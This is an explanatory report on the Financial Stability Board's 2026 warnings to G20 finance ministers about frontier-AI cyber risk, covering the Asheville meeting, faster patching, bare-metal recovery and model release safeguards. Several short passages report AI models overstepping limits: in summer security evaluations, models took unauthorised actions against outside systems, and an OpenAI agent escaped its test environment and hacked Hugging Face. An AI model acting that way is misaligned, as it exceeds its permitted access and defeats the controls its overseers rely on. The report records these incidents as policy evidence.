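# The G20 finance ministers' meeting in Asheville, 2026, and the Financial Stability Board's warnings on AI

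## The FSB, the G20 finance track and the Asheville meeting

On 31 August 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors risks to the global financial system, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of the world's major economies. Bailey warned of the cyber risk from frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and of a market correction that borrowing and optimism about AI could deepen. The ministers and governors met that day and the next in Asheville, North Carolina. The United States, as host, closed the meeting with a Chair's Statement that China accepted only in part. The statement treats AI mainly as a source of growth and briefly acknowledges its risks. In October Bailey wrote to the G20 again, the FSB finalised a set of practices for financial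 institutions adopting AI, and the ministers and governors held their last scheduled meeting of the year in Bangkok.

### The G20 finance track

The G20 has no founding treaty and no power to make laws. The Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that scrutinises the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, describes it as an informal forum whose presidency rotates every year. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. The United States took over the presidency from South Africa on 1 December 2025.

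In the finance track, G20 finance ministers and central bank governors meet regularly to discuss economic and financial policy. Their deputies meet beforehand, and the heads of state and government hold a separate summit at the end of the year. The presidency chooses the topics. In the US Treasury's *Secretary Bessent Announces 2026 G20 Finance Track Agenda*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed financial regulation, global imbalances (large and lasting trade surpluses and deficits), sovereign debt, digital assets, cross-border payments and financial literacy. The list did not include AI, but the US presidency had asked the FSB for a report on it, according to the FSB announcement that Basar reprinted in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026).

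G20 innovation ministers began a separate meeting in Chapel Hill, also in North Carolina, on 1 September and agreed the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026) the next day. In *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, an assessment for the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, Kirton (2026) judges that the finance ministers in Asheville largely left AI to the innovation ministers.

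Kirton reports that the United States did not invite South Africa, a G20 member, to Asheville, but did invite six guest countries, including Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. The FSB also attended, along with the IMF, the World Bank, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Executives from private companies joined some of the discussions.

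### What the Financial Stability Board is

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 founded the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in 1999. In April 2009, during the global financial crisis, the G20 leaders replaced it with the FSB, which had a wider mandate and more members. In January 2013 the FSB became a not-for-profit association under Swiss law with its seat in Basel, according to an FSB history (2020). This gave it legal personality but no authority over its members.

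Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), the FSB assesses vulnerabilities in the global financial system, advises on market developments and their implications for regulation, and promotes the exchange of information among the authorities responsible for financial stability. It also coordinates the work of the specialised bodies that write international standards, such as the Basel Committee for banks. The FSB can develop standards or principles itself where a gap falls outside those bodies' fields or cuts across several of them. AI in finance cuts across several, since banks, insurers and securities firms all use the same technology and often buy it from the same suppliers.

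None of this is legally binding, because Article 23 of the Charter rules out any intention to create legal rights or obligations. National authorities keep the legal powers, so an FSB recommendation on banks takes effect in Britain when the Bank of England writes it into its own rules, and in the United States when the Federal Reserve or another regulator does the same. Members do commit to implementing international standards and to letting other members review their record. The FSB publishes the results, so a country that ignores its recommendations faces peer pressure and bad publicity, but no penalty.

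The FSB has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions, and from the European Union. Besides the G20 countries, these include Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland. For most, the finance ministry and central bank are members, and for many, a market regulator is too. Britain has three members (the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority) and so does the United States (the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission). The IMF, the World Bank, the OECD, the Bank for International Settlements and the standard-setting bodies are also members. The Plenary is the FSB's only decision-making body, and its participants are central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies, deputy finance ministers or officials close to those ranks.

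The FSB's Plenary decides by consensus, so any principles or guidance it adopts on AI need the assent of both Chinese and American authorities. Its members are financial authorities, and the Charter's membership list, last amended in 2018, contains no technology ministry, cyber security agency or body that tests AI models. Bailey asked for safeguards on how developers release advanced models, which FSB members mostly cannot deliver without other parts of their governments. The FSB (2026) acknowledged this in its press release on the August letter, where it promised to look at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

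Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote the letter because he also chairs the FSB. The Plenary picks the chair from among its own representatives for a three-year term, renewable once, and the job has gone to a serving central banker who keeps his post at home. Bailey took over on 1 July 2025 (Bailey, 2025, *FSB Chair’s letter To G20 Finance Ministers And Central Bank Governors*). Under the Charter, the chair is the FSB's principal spokesperson and, in that role, owes his duty only to the FSB and its members. The August letter is therefore an FSB document, not a British government position or a Bank of England forecast, although Bailey presumably draws on what he sees in London.

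### Letters, communiqués and Chair's Statements

The Charter obliges the FSB to report regularly to the G20, and a chair's letter is the covering note to those reports. In it, the chair points to the risks that he thinks the ministers should attend to and introduces the documents that the FSB is delivering. Bailey (2025), *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, written for the October 2025 meeting, does both. The ministers need not reply or act. The FSB's *Reports to the G20* catalogue lists one letter for each of the three finance track meetings of 2026, so it was routine for Bailey to write in August, though the content of his letter was less routine.

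The ministers set out their own view in a communiqué, a joint text that requires unanimous support, so a single member can block it, as Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* notes. Brown's (2026) *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* explains that a communiqué shows where the largest economies agree on shared problems and on what to do about them. If a member blocks it, the presidency usually issues a text on its own authority, either a chair's summary or, as at Asheville, a Chair's Statement. Several finance track meetings since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 have ended this way, including the one in Washington in October 2025. Neither kind of text has legal force, but a government can be held politically to a communiqué it signed, whereas it can disown a Chair's Statement as the host's account.

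Chair's Statements can reflect very different levels of agreement, as the two that the United States issued before October 2026 show. The US Treasury's *Chair’s Statement of the United States G20 Presidency* (2026), on the April meeting in Washington, is one paragraph on issues that "many members" raised, mostly food and fertiliser supplies. It does not mention AI. The US Treasury's *G20 Chair’s Statement* (2026), from Asheville, runs to 17 paragraphs and uses "we" throughout. A footnote records that all members present agreed to it except China, which objected to paragraphs 4, 10, 11 and 13.

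None of the paragraphs cited in that footnote mentions AI. Paragraph 4 concerns wars, supply chains and navigation through the Strait of Hormuz; paragraphs 10 and 11 concern global imbalances and the IMF's scrutiny of them; paragraph 13 concerns the restructuring of government debts. By the presidency's account, then, China did not object to the AI passages, which come close to having the standing of communiqué language. They lack only the agreement of South Africa, which did not attend. With South Africa absent, 20 of the 21 members could have agreed and 19 did, which is the figure Bessent gave reporters.

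China presented the outcome differently. In remarks included in Sinocism's *Why China Regrets That This G20 Meeting Failed to Issue a Communiqué*, a Chinese spokesperson expressed deep regret that the meeting had produced no communiqué and called on the G20 to work by consensus and equal participation. The spokesperson also complained about the handling of the disputed economic issues, which, rather than AI, had divided the meeting.

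### The sequence of events in 2026

Bailey's August letter was dated 28 August, three days before it was published, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026). The Treasury scheduled the deputies' meetings in Asheville for 29 and 30 August. If the deputies settled most of the wording, as is usual, the letter came late for anyone who wanted its warnings in the text.

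| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Bailey writes to the G20, chiefly about the conflict in the Middle East |
| 16 April | The finance ministers and governors meet in Washington; the US presidency issues a one-paragraph Chair's Statement on 20 April |
| June | The FSB opens a consultation on 12 practices for financial institutions adopting AI, with replies due by 22 July |
| 28 August | Date of Bailey's second letter of the year, with its warnings on frontier AI |
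| 31 August | The FSB publishes the letter, and the Asheville meeting begins |
| 1 September | The Asheville meeting ends with a Chair's Statement |
| 12 October | The FSB publishes Bailey's third letter of the year, which introduces the finalised AI practices |
| 15 October | The finance ministers and governors meet in Bangkok |
| 14–15 December | President Trump is due to host the G20 leaders' summit in Miami |

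### From the April letter to the August letter

Bailey's letter of 13 April, which the FSB (2026) published ahead of the Washington meeting, is about the economic consequences of the conflict in the Middle East. The conflict had pushed up energy prices and government bond yields, and Bailey worried that this shock would combine with existing weaknesses in the financial system. He was less concerned about any single weakness than about several causing trouble at once, which he called a "double or triple 'whammy'". In its accompanying press release, the FSB (2026) identified three areas for closer monitoring.

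One was the market for government bonds. A limited number of funds had bought large holdings with borrowed money, following similar strategies in several countries. If prices moved against them, they might all have to sell at once, and buyers could become scarce in markets on which the rest of finance depends. Another was the price of assets such as shares and corporate bonds. Prices were high by historical standards and investors were accepting little extra return for risk, so bad economic news could bring a sharp fall. The third was private credit, or loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. Some investors were already asking for their money back, and because outsiders can see little of what these funds hold, trouble at a few borrowers could frighten investors away from the whole sector.

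In his April letter, FSB chair Bailey discussed AI in only three sentences, all in the context of asset prices. He named AI-related businesses as an example of sectors whose valuations were already stretched before the conflict. He explained that these companies must finance very large investments while future returns remain uncertain, and that the conflict could make this weakness worse. The letter does not discuss cyber risk, frontier models or banks' use of AI.

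By the end of August, the FSB also saw AI as a threat to the systems banks run on. The summary of Bailey's August letter (Bailey, 2026) repeats all three concerns from April, and the FSB's press release adds a recent rise in borrowing to buy shares. The new concern is frontier AI, which Bailey thought could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. The FSB put this warning at the top of its press release.

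The FSB's press release uses the phrase "most immediate concern" for cyber risk straight after a sentence on the abilities and dangers of frontier models. The phrase is more naturally read as ranking cyber risk first among the concerns about those models, rather than above a bond market crisis or a crash in share prices. Both the body of the press release and the summary of the letter discuss the market risks first. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, may therefore overstate the shift in reporting that Bailey had described cyber risk from frontier AI as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system.

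Anthropic's Mythos model was part of what changed in between. In its commentary on the June consultation, the law firm Linklaters noted growing concern about what advanced AI systems meant for cyber security in financial services, and attributed it in part to the announcement of Mythos. The firm also saw regulators looking harder at operational resilience, an institution's ability to keep its services going through a disruption. This is a law firm's reading of the mood among clients and supervisors, and the FSB named no company or model in its August press release. Still, the timing is consistent with that reading. The practices in the FSB's June consultation cover the adoption of AI by financial institutions in general, and the FSB has noted, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions*, that it did not develop them specifically for the risks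 of frontier models.

Martin writes that Bailey's warning followed a series of cyber security evaluations over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute, in which advanced models took unauthorised actions against outside parties' systems.

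## Frontier AI as a cyber risk to the financial system

Bailey warns that frontier models are becoming more autonomous and better at the tasks attackers need done, which could make cyber attacks faster, more numerous and cheaper. He also warns that because financial firms rely on a few technology suppliers, one successful attack could disable many firms at once, in several countries. Customers and investors might then lose confidence in the whole system, including firms that the attack never reached. He hedges the crucial steps in the passages quoted in CIR Magazine's *Bailey warns G20 over AI cyber risk to markets*, writing that frontier AI "may" be able to change cyber risk and that this "could" undermine confidence.

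### What frontier models can do

The best public evidence on capability comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. Tronco (2026) reports, in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, Anthropic's finding that the model identified and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw unknown to the software's maker, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it. Banks use these operating systems and browsers too. Within days, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of banks to discuss the risk.

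Mythos did this when a user directed it to, so the result is better evidence of skill than of autonomy. The unauthorised actions that models took in the summer's security evaluations are more relevant to autonomy.

After exploiting a flaw, an intruder who wants to disable a bank must still get from the first compromised machine to the systems that matter, avoid detection, and do damage that the bank cannot quickly undo. Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August suggests that AI adds speed and scale to familiar methods of attack without replacing them, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). If so, banks' existing defences are still the right ones, but people may not be able to operate them fast enough. Bailey's argument still holds, because it concerns the speed, scale and economics of attacks and does not assume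 a new kind of attack.

### Faster, more numerous and cheaper attacks

The evidence that attacks are getting faster is fairly strong. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Estonian officials, bankers and technologists, says that the time between a flaw being published and first being exploited has fallen from months to days, and sometimes to hours. The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes after breaking in to start moving through a victim's systems, 65 percent faster than a year earlier (Stevenson, *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, 2026). These figures predate Mythos, so they cannot measure its effect.

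Stanciuc (2026), in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system*, puts an economic argument at the centre of Bailey's case. Attackers used to need skilled people to study a target, write convincing messages to its staff and turn a flaw into a working exploit. If a model does that work for very little money, targets that were once not worth the effort become worthwhile, and an attacker can try many of them at once. Defenders see no equivalent fall in the cost of protecting everything they must protect. Raieste and colleagues argue that defensive effort rises linearly with the volume of attacks, so defenders cannot hope to match attackers' spending. This may be too pessimistic, since defenders can automate too.

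Evidence on the number of attacks is much weaker. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By Stevenson's count, it added 246 in the first nine months of 2026, against 245 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about a third higher. But the number of flaws does not show how many times attackers used each one. The nonprofit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counted 1,969 data breaches in the first half of 2026, about 10 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025. Specialists told Stevenson that ransomware and the exploitation of software flaws had both increased, but that better detection, changing disclosure rules and incomplete records ruled out any definitive total.

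The main difficulty for Bailey's argument is that the expected wave of attacks had not arrived when he made it. Martin wrote on 1 September that companies such as Microsoft were issuing visibly more patches, but that nobody had yet observed widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. Attackers may have lacked access to the best models. The US administration had tightly controlled the release of Mythos, at one point restricting it to US nationals, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026). Defenders may also have patched in time, or failed to notice some of the attacks. These explanations have very different implications for the following year, but public data cannot distinguish between them.

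Later reports tend to support Bailey's view. International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) cites a Reuters survey that found sharp increases in security incidents and growing strain on the firms that help victims respond, some of which reported unprecedented demand. These firms see only the cases that clients bring them, and they have a commercial interest in demand for their services. Central banks' reports were more mixed. Tronco cites a survey of 45 central banks in which more than two-fifths reported an increase in cyber attacks over the past year, which suggests that most did not.

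The intelligence chiefs of the Five Eyes, the alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, urged organisations in June to strengthen their defences before AI-accelerated attacks outpaced them, according to International Business Times UK's *Spy Agencies Say AI Cyber Threats Are Only Months Away* (2026). In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, rated systemic cyber risk "severe" and issued a formal warning about frontier models. The IMF had given its own warning in May. These bodies and the FSB were presumably all reacting to the same few demonstrations of what models can do, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of warnings suggests. Stanciuc gives weight to the IMF reaching a similar conclusion to the FSB independently, but the IMF is a member of the FSB.

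Defenders have the same models, which is probably the best reason to doubt that AI favours attackers. Axios reports in *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) that Microsoft released fixes for more than 600 vulnerabilities in July, a record, and that security researchers credit AI with helping to uncover more flaws than ever. Attackers can no longer use a flaw that defenders find and close first. The US government has also opened a clearinghouse for reporting vulnerabilities found with AI. Bailey accepts the point, writing of "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence", and Martin reports that the FSB is examining how financial firms can safely use frontier models for that purpose.

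Still, finding a flaw protects nobody until the firms that run the software install the fix, and publishing the fix gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw is. Firms therefore need to install it before attackers can work out how to exploit the flaw. If that now takes hours, a bank's security depends largely on how quickly it can update its systems without breaking them.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

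A third-party provider is an outside firm, such as a cloud company or software supplier, that many financial institutions depend on. Bailey thinks frontier AI is especially dangerous to confidence because of "highly concentrated third-party service providers", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. Two competing banks with different loans may keep their records with the same cloud company and use the same security software. An attacker who compromises one of these shared suppliers does not have to break into each bank separately.

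This part of the argument has the firmest evidence, because suppliers have already failed. In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update knocked Microsoft systems offline around the world. Among other effects, it locked payroll companies' clients out of their accounts and delayed some employees' pay. The Financial Stability Board speech *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world* describes a more recent failure at Google Cloud in London, which disrupted the digital bank Revolut's app, card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals, as well as services at several other institutions. Criminal attacks can have similar effects on a smaller scale. Tronco reports that ransomware at the payment processor BridgePay in February forced some US merchants and local governments to accept only cash.

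The CrowdStrike case was an accident, however, and accidents may be the more common danger. The Record reported that an earlier edition of Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of the gravest risks to the country, put the chance of an accidental technological failure in critical financial infrastructure above 25 percent, and the chance of the cyber attacks it considered at 5 to 25 percent over two years. Tronco cites outages at the American banks Chase and Wells Fargo in the autumn of 2026 as signs that the cyber threat is real, but *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists delays at Chase among several disruptions that people attributed to software defects, patching work and old network equipment.

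Concentration may also have security benefits. A large cloud company can afford better security staff than a small bank can, and it may get early access to the best models for defence. Moving every bank onto its own systems could increase the number of successful attacks, though each would affect fewer people. In the passages that CIR Magazine quotes, Bailey asks for resilience among the suppliers and does not call for breaking them up. Resilience is a more modest and practical demand, although financial regulators may have limited authority over technology companies.

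### One bank's outage and a systemic event

Financial institutions regularly suffer cyber attacks that don't threaten the financial system. The Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, a scenario for a British retail bank, describes an attack that leaves the bank unable to restore its central banking software in time, so customers cannot reach their accounts. But other banks would still be open, payments between them would still settle, and the authorities could focus on helping one firm.

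A cyber incident becomes systemic when the harm spreads from the firms under attack to firms that were working normally. If a large payment system stops, a company that expects money from its customers may be unable to pay its suppliers and staff, and those suppliers may in turn miss payments. The IMF has warned, in work that Tronco cites, that cyber incidents can cause funding problems for companies and even threaten their solvency. Harm can also spread through uncertainty, because a bank that cannot tell what another bank owes or owns has reason to hold on to its cash, and depositors who read about vanished balances elsewhere have reason to move their savings.

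Two opinion surveys suggest that central banks and private financial firms take this seriously. OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and public investors, and the technology company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks on 1 December. More than 70 percent said that a 24-hour outage at their country's largest payment provider would pose a critical or significant threat to financial stability, Tronco reports. Ninety-two percent said that offline payment methods were unavailable, or available only in limited or proprietary forms. The Bank of England's survey for the first half of 2026, cited in the UK government's *The value of resilience*, found that 82 percent of British banks, insurers and asset managers named cyber attacks among the five biggest risks to the financial system, up ten percentage points from 2024.

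According to PYMNTS's *Financial Stability Council Trains Its Lens on Cyberattacks and AI*, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, considers cyber risk a credible route to a systemic crisis but has noted that incidents have not yet caused a major disruption to financial stability. In 2024, Tronco notes, the IMF put extreme direct losses from cyber incidents at $2.5 billion, over four times their 2017 level, but a large international bank could absorb a loss of that size.

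Bailey's argument therefore depends much more on confidence than on money lost. People seem to put up with a banking app that fails for an afternoon, probably because they assume their balance will be there when the app comes back. An attack that destroyed or altered balances would take away that assumption, and the many outages banks have survived are weak evidence of how people would then behave.

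The danger also crosses borders because banks in different countries use the same software and cloud services. Fitzgerald (2026), in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, quotes Bailey as saying that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", which is why he wants safeguards on the release of advanced models everywhere.

### Why faster patching is itself a risk

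A patch changes working software and can break something, so before installing one, a bank normally tests it on a copy of its systems, schedules the installation for a quiet hour and prepares a way to reverse it. This process is slow, which was tolerable for years because attackers were slow too. ABA Banking Journal's *FSB chair urges financial institutions, tech providers to prepare for AI risks* (2026) reports that Bailey told firms to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching.

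Installing more patches can cause more outages, even without an attack. In an invented example, a bank installs 200 patches a month and 0.5 percent of them cause an outage, so it can expect one outage a month. If AI helps researchers find so many flaws that the bank must install 1,000 patches a month, the same failure rate produces five outages. If the bank also rushes its testing and the failure rate doubles to 1 percent, it can expect ten.

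The disruption could be worse than calculated, because the calculation assumes that each outage affects only one bank. Banks that use the same software install the same patches, often in the same week, so a faulty patch can disrupt many of them at once, as happened in the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

Organisations are under pressure to patch software faster. In May, American officials were discussing whether to cut the time that government agencies have to fix flaws under active attack from two or three weeks to three days, according to *US weighs slashing vulnerability patching deadlines as AI-driven threats accelerate* (Doyle, 2026). In July a Microsoft executive warned customers to expect "a higher volume of security updates", The Stack reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that organisations which fail to keep up with the faster cycle will face greater operational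 risk. Banks can therefore run into trouble by patching too quickly or too slowly, and the safe range between the two is shrinking.

One solution is to patch selectively. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws gained 246 entries in nine months across all software makers, while Microsoft alone fixed more than 600 flaws in July. Attackers are known to use only a small share of the flaws available to them, so a bank can rush the few most important patches and test the rest properly. But this works only while exploiting flaws takes enough effort that attackers have to be selective. The National Cyber Security Centre expects that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly. Past exploitation would then be a less reliable guide to which flaws can wait.

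### What Bailey asks of firms

Bailey asks banks and other financial institutions, the payment and settlement systems that connect them, and their technology suppliers to strengthen vulnerability management. This means knowing what software they run, finding its flaws, deciding which to fix first and checking that the fixes have worked. Large banks already do this, but they now need to do it faster, which means speeding up testing as well as installation.

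He also wants them to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". This is hard because a bank's usual crisis plan assumes that other firms are working normally, so it can switch to another supplier, send payments through another bank and hire specialists to remove the intruder. In a simultaneous disruption, the other supplier may depend on the same cloud, the other bank may be down and every victim will be calling the same specialists. International Business Times describes strain on response firms, which suggests that banks may not be able to count on hiring specialists even without a systemic event. A useful exercise would have to include competitors and suppliers and settle in advance whose systems are restored first.

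Bailey's remaining request concerns recovery, including the ability to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal". The FSB has long worked on recovery. Finextra's *FSB publishes cyber incident and response recovery toolkit* describes an earlier collection of 49 practices, with restoration and recovery as one of its seven components. The FSB's new practices on AI adoption also cover cyber and third-party risk. Bailey's reference to bare metal is more specific and implies an attack much more destructive than one that steals a database or takes systems offline for a day.

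### Bare-metal recovery and the National Risk Register

Bare-metal recovery means rebuilding from empty hardware. The bank starts with machines known to be clean, reinstalls the operating systems from trusted copies, and rebuilds the network and the system that controls who may log in. It then reinstalls its banking software and loads its data from a copy the attacker could not reach. The bank starts over because an intruder may have hidden a way back in. The Cabinet Office notes in its scenario for a retail bank that patching the original flaw is not enough once an attacker has compromised the network.

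Ordinary backups may not help after a cyberattack. Many firms continuously copy their records to a second data centre, which protects them well against a fire. But if an attacker corrupts the records in the first centre, the second may copy the corruption within seconds.

The National Risk Register contains a scenario of this kind. An earlier version, the Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, describes a hostile state or criminal group attacking one financial market infrastructure, a network such as a payment system that carries financial transactions. The attackers overwrite data on its hard drives, infect them with malware and encrypt an available backup. The infrastructure is completely out of action for at least a week and partly out of action for a few more weeks. Full recovery could take months, and some data might be permanently lost or corrupted.

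The latest version, in the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is more pessimistic about recovery. Martin reports that restoring the systems could take years, and that people who no longer trusted account balances and transaction records might withdraw enough money to threaten financial stability. The register describes a reasonable worst case for emergency planners, not a forecast. A capable state could have carried out the attack in the older version without AI, but AI would put the same attack within reach of more people.

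The scenario shows why a bank needs up-to-date records as well as working computers. Suppose a payment system's last clean copy dates from Monday night, and a company paid its supplier £1 million on Tuesday morning. After the rebuild, the system shows the money still in the company's account, while the supplier's records show that it has arrived and perhaps that it has already been spent. Staff would have to settle this payment, and millions of others, by comparing records from every institution involved, some of which might have lost their own records in the same attack.

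Another scenario in the 2026 register, an attack on British data centres that several companies share, shows the difference between the two problems. The government gives the attack a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, disaster recovery would take days or weeks, but restoring the information could take years. Replacing the hardware would not speed up that restoration if the attacker had reached every copy of the data. A firm that takes Bailey's request seriously therefore has to keep at least one recent copy disconnected from its network and practise rebuilding from it.

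## Safeguards for releasing advanced AI models

Faster patching and offline backups help banks cope with attackers who already have a capable model. In the August letter, Bailey also asked governments to act earlier, while developers are still building such models and deciding who may use them. According to Fitzgerald, Bailey wrote that many countries had no protocols for how companies develop, release and deploy the most advanced models, which heightened risks "for the financial sector and beyond". Seers reports for Reuters that Bailey wanted support for safe and responsible release "on a global basis" to be a priority. He linked this to economic growth as well as financial stability, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

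### What the request covers

Development, release and deployment call for different safeguards. During development, a company trains a model and tests it internally, so it needs secure test environments and protection against theft. Release means giving outsiders access, either through the company's own servers, where it can monitor and block users, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Once the weights are published, anyone can run a copy, and the company cannot recall it. Deployment means putting a model to use, for example as an agent with access to a firm's email and databases.

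Rules on release alone would not be enough, because a model can cause harm during testing. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled environment during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. A check on who could buy or download the model would not have prevented this. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot", Fitzgerald reports. Bailey wrote that "recent developments" had drawn his attention to the missing protocols, but he did not refer to the incident directly.

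Two letters Bailey wrote in July 2026 give a better idea of the protocols he had in mind. On 9 July he told the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee that some restriction of access was "an important component of managing the risks" (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). Two weeks later he wrote that the Bank of England had called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before wider deployment (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*).

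He went into more detail in an article for the Bank's website on 30 September. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he called rigorous testing "a sensible starting point" and wanted it both before and after deployment, so that people could still intervene effectively. He thought a more formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was not the right place to start. *Bailey calls for greater AI testing as risks to economy rise* (Lyon, 2026) presents the article as a call for governments to increase testing before models reach the public.

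Bailey was therefore asking for far less than a licensing system, and a government that dislikes regulation could agree to much of it. However, a test protects nobody unless someone is willing and able to delay a release when the result is bad. Companies sometimes do this themselves. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that in September OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But OpenAI set those standards and made the decision, and a competitor could have decided differently.

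### Release, adoption and defence

Bailey told the Treasury Committee on 14 July that frontier AI as a cyber threat and banks' own use of AI "need to be kept separate", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The cyber threat calls for work by governments and developers, which can control access to a model, and by banks, which can prepare for attackers who have one.

| Task | Who does it | What it can prevent |
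|---|---|---|
| Controlling a model's release | AI developers and the governments that oversee them | Attackers getting a dangerous model before defenders have prepared |
| Adopting a model safely | Banks and their supervisors | Harm from a bank's own AI, such as bad lending decisions |
| Defending against attackers | Banks, their suppliers and their supervisors | Break-ins, or lasting damage from them |

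Adopting AI also raises questions about legal liability. Bailey gave the committee the example of a bank that lets an AI agent trade on its behalf. A human agent who exceeds his instructions may be liable for the result, but software has no legal personality. Bailey said his understanding, as a non-lawyer, was that the bank would then be responsible for everything the AI agent did.

Canada's banking supervisor published a bulletin in April on what frontier AI means for the security of the institutions it oversees. The bulletin named Claude Mythos Preview and referred firms to existing guidelines on cyber risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers, Wealth Professional reports. Banks have to follow such guidelines whether or not they use AI.

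A hypothetical bank uses no AI, but it sends payment files with a program from an outside supplier, as hundreds of other banks do. An attacker gives a frontier model a copy of the program. The model finds a flaw that nobody had noticed and writes code to exploit it. The attacker can now try to break into every bank that runs the program.

Rules on adoption would not protect this bank, because it has no AI model to test, document or supervise. Good defences might help it detect the intruder early or restore its records afterwards, but it could not install a fix that did not exist yet. A release safeguard could prevent the attack altogether. If the developer tested the model, saw that it could find such flaws and gave the supplier access before the public, the supplier could find and fix this flaw first.

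The categories overlap a little. Some of the FSB's practices on AI adoption would also help financial institutions respond to the risks of frontier models, according to Mondaq (2026). In his July letter to Hillier, Bailey mentions a practice on managing cyber risk that draws on early lessons from frontier AI. Following it might help a bank recover faster from an attack, but it wouldn't take the model away from the attacker.

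### How much time a safeguard can buy

Release safeguards mainly give defenders a head start. Nathanaël Benjamin, who appeared before the committee with Bailey, said defenders typically get access to new capabilities before attackers do, which gives them time to find weaknesses and prepare for faster patching. By 22 May, for example, Anthropic said it had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Not all of these will have been real flaws, and those that were still had to be fixed after they were found.

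Suppose the developer in the invented example gives suppliers and banks access 60 days before the public. The supplier takes 40 days to find and fix the flaw, and the banks take ten more to install the fix, finishing ten days before the public release. But if a developer in a country without safeguards publishes an equally capable model on day 30, attackers have 20 days to use the flaw. A single country with weak safeguards can therefore undo much of the benefit for everyone, which is the best argument for Bailey's insistence on a global approach.

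There is good reason to doubt that restricting access to these models will work for long. Bailey told the committee that developers expected open-source versions, which would make access much harder to restrict, and that China might be some months behind but was "not that far behind". He also said that a more powerful model replaces each one after only two or three months. In his letter to Hillier, he added that the guardrails meant to stop people using widely available models for attacks are not universally reliable. Release safeguards can probably delay the spread of a given capability but not stop it, though the delay is still useful if banks and their suppliers use it to fix weaknesses in their systems.

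In the same letter, Bailey gave reasons why defenders might have more time than the test results implied. Models that succeed in simulated attacks may fail against well-defended targets, and they can be expensive to use at scale. But he warned against relying on these limits, because models had already overcome other limits that had looked important.

Restricting access can also hurt defenders. In late May, six weeks after Mythos first caused concern, British banks still could not use it to check their own systems. Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but there appeared to be a political hold-up, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). At one point the US administration limited access to US nationals, which may have kept out some attackers but would also have excluded foreign banks running the same software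 as American ones. A global safeguard would need to keep attackers out while giving trusted defenders in other countries early access.

### Whose job this is

The FSB can do little about this by itself because it works through financial regulators, which usually don't oversee AI developers that aren't financial firms.

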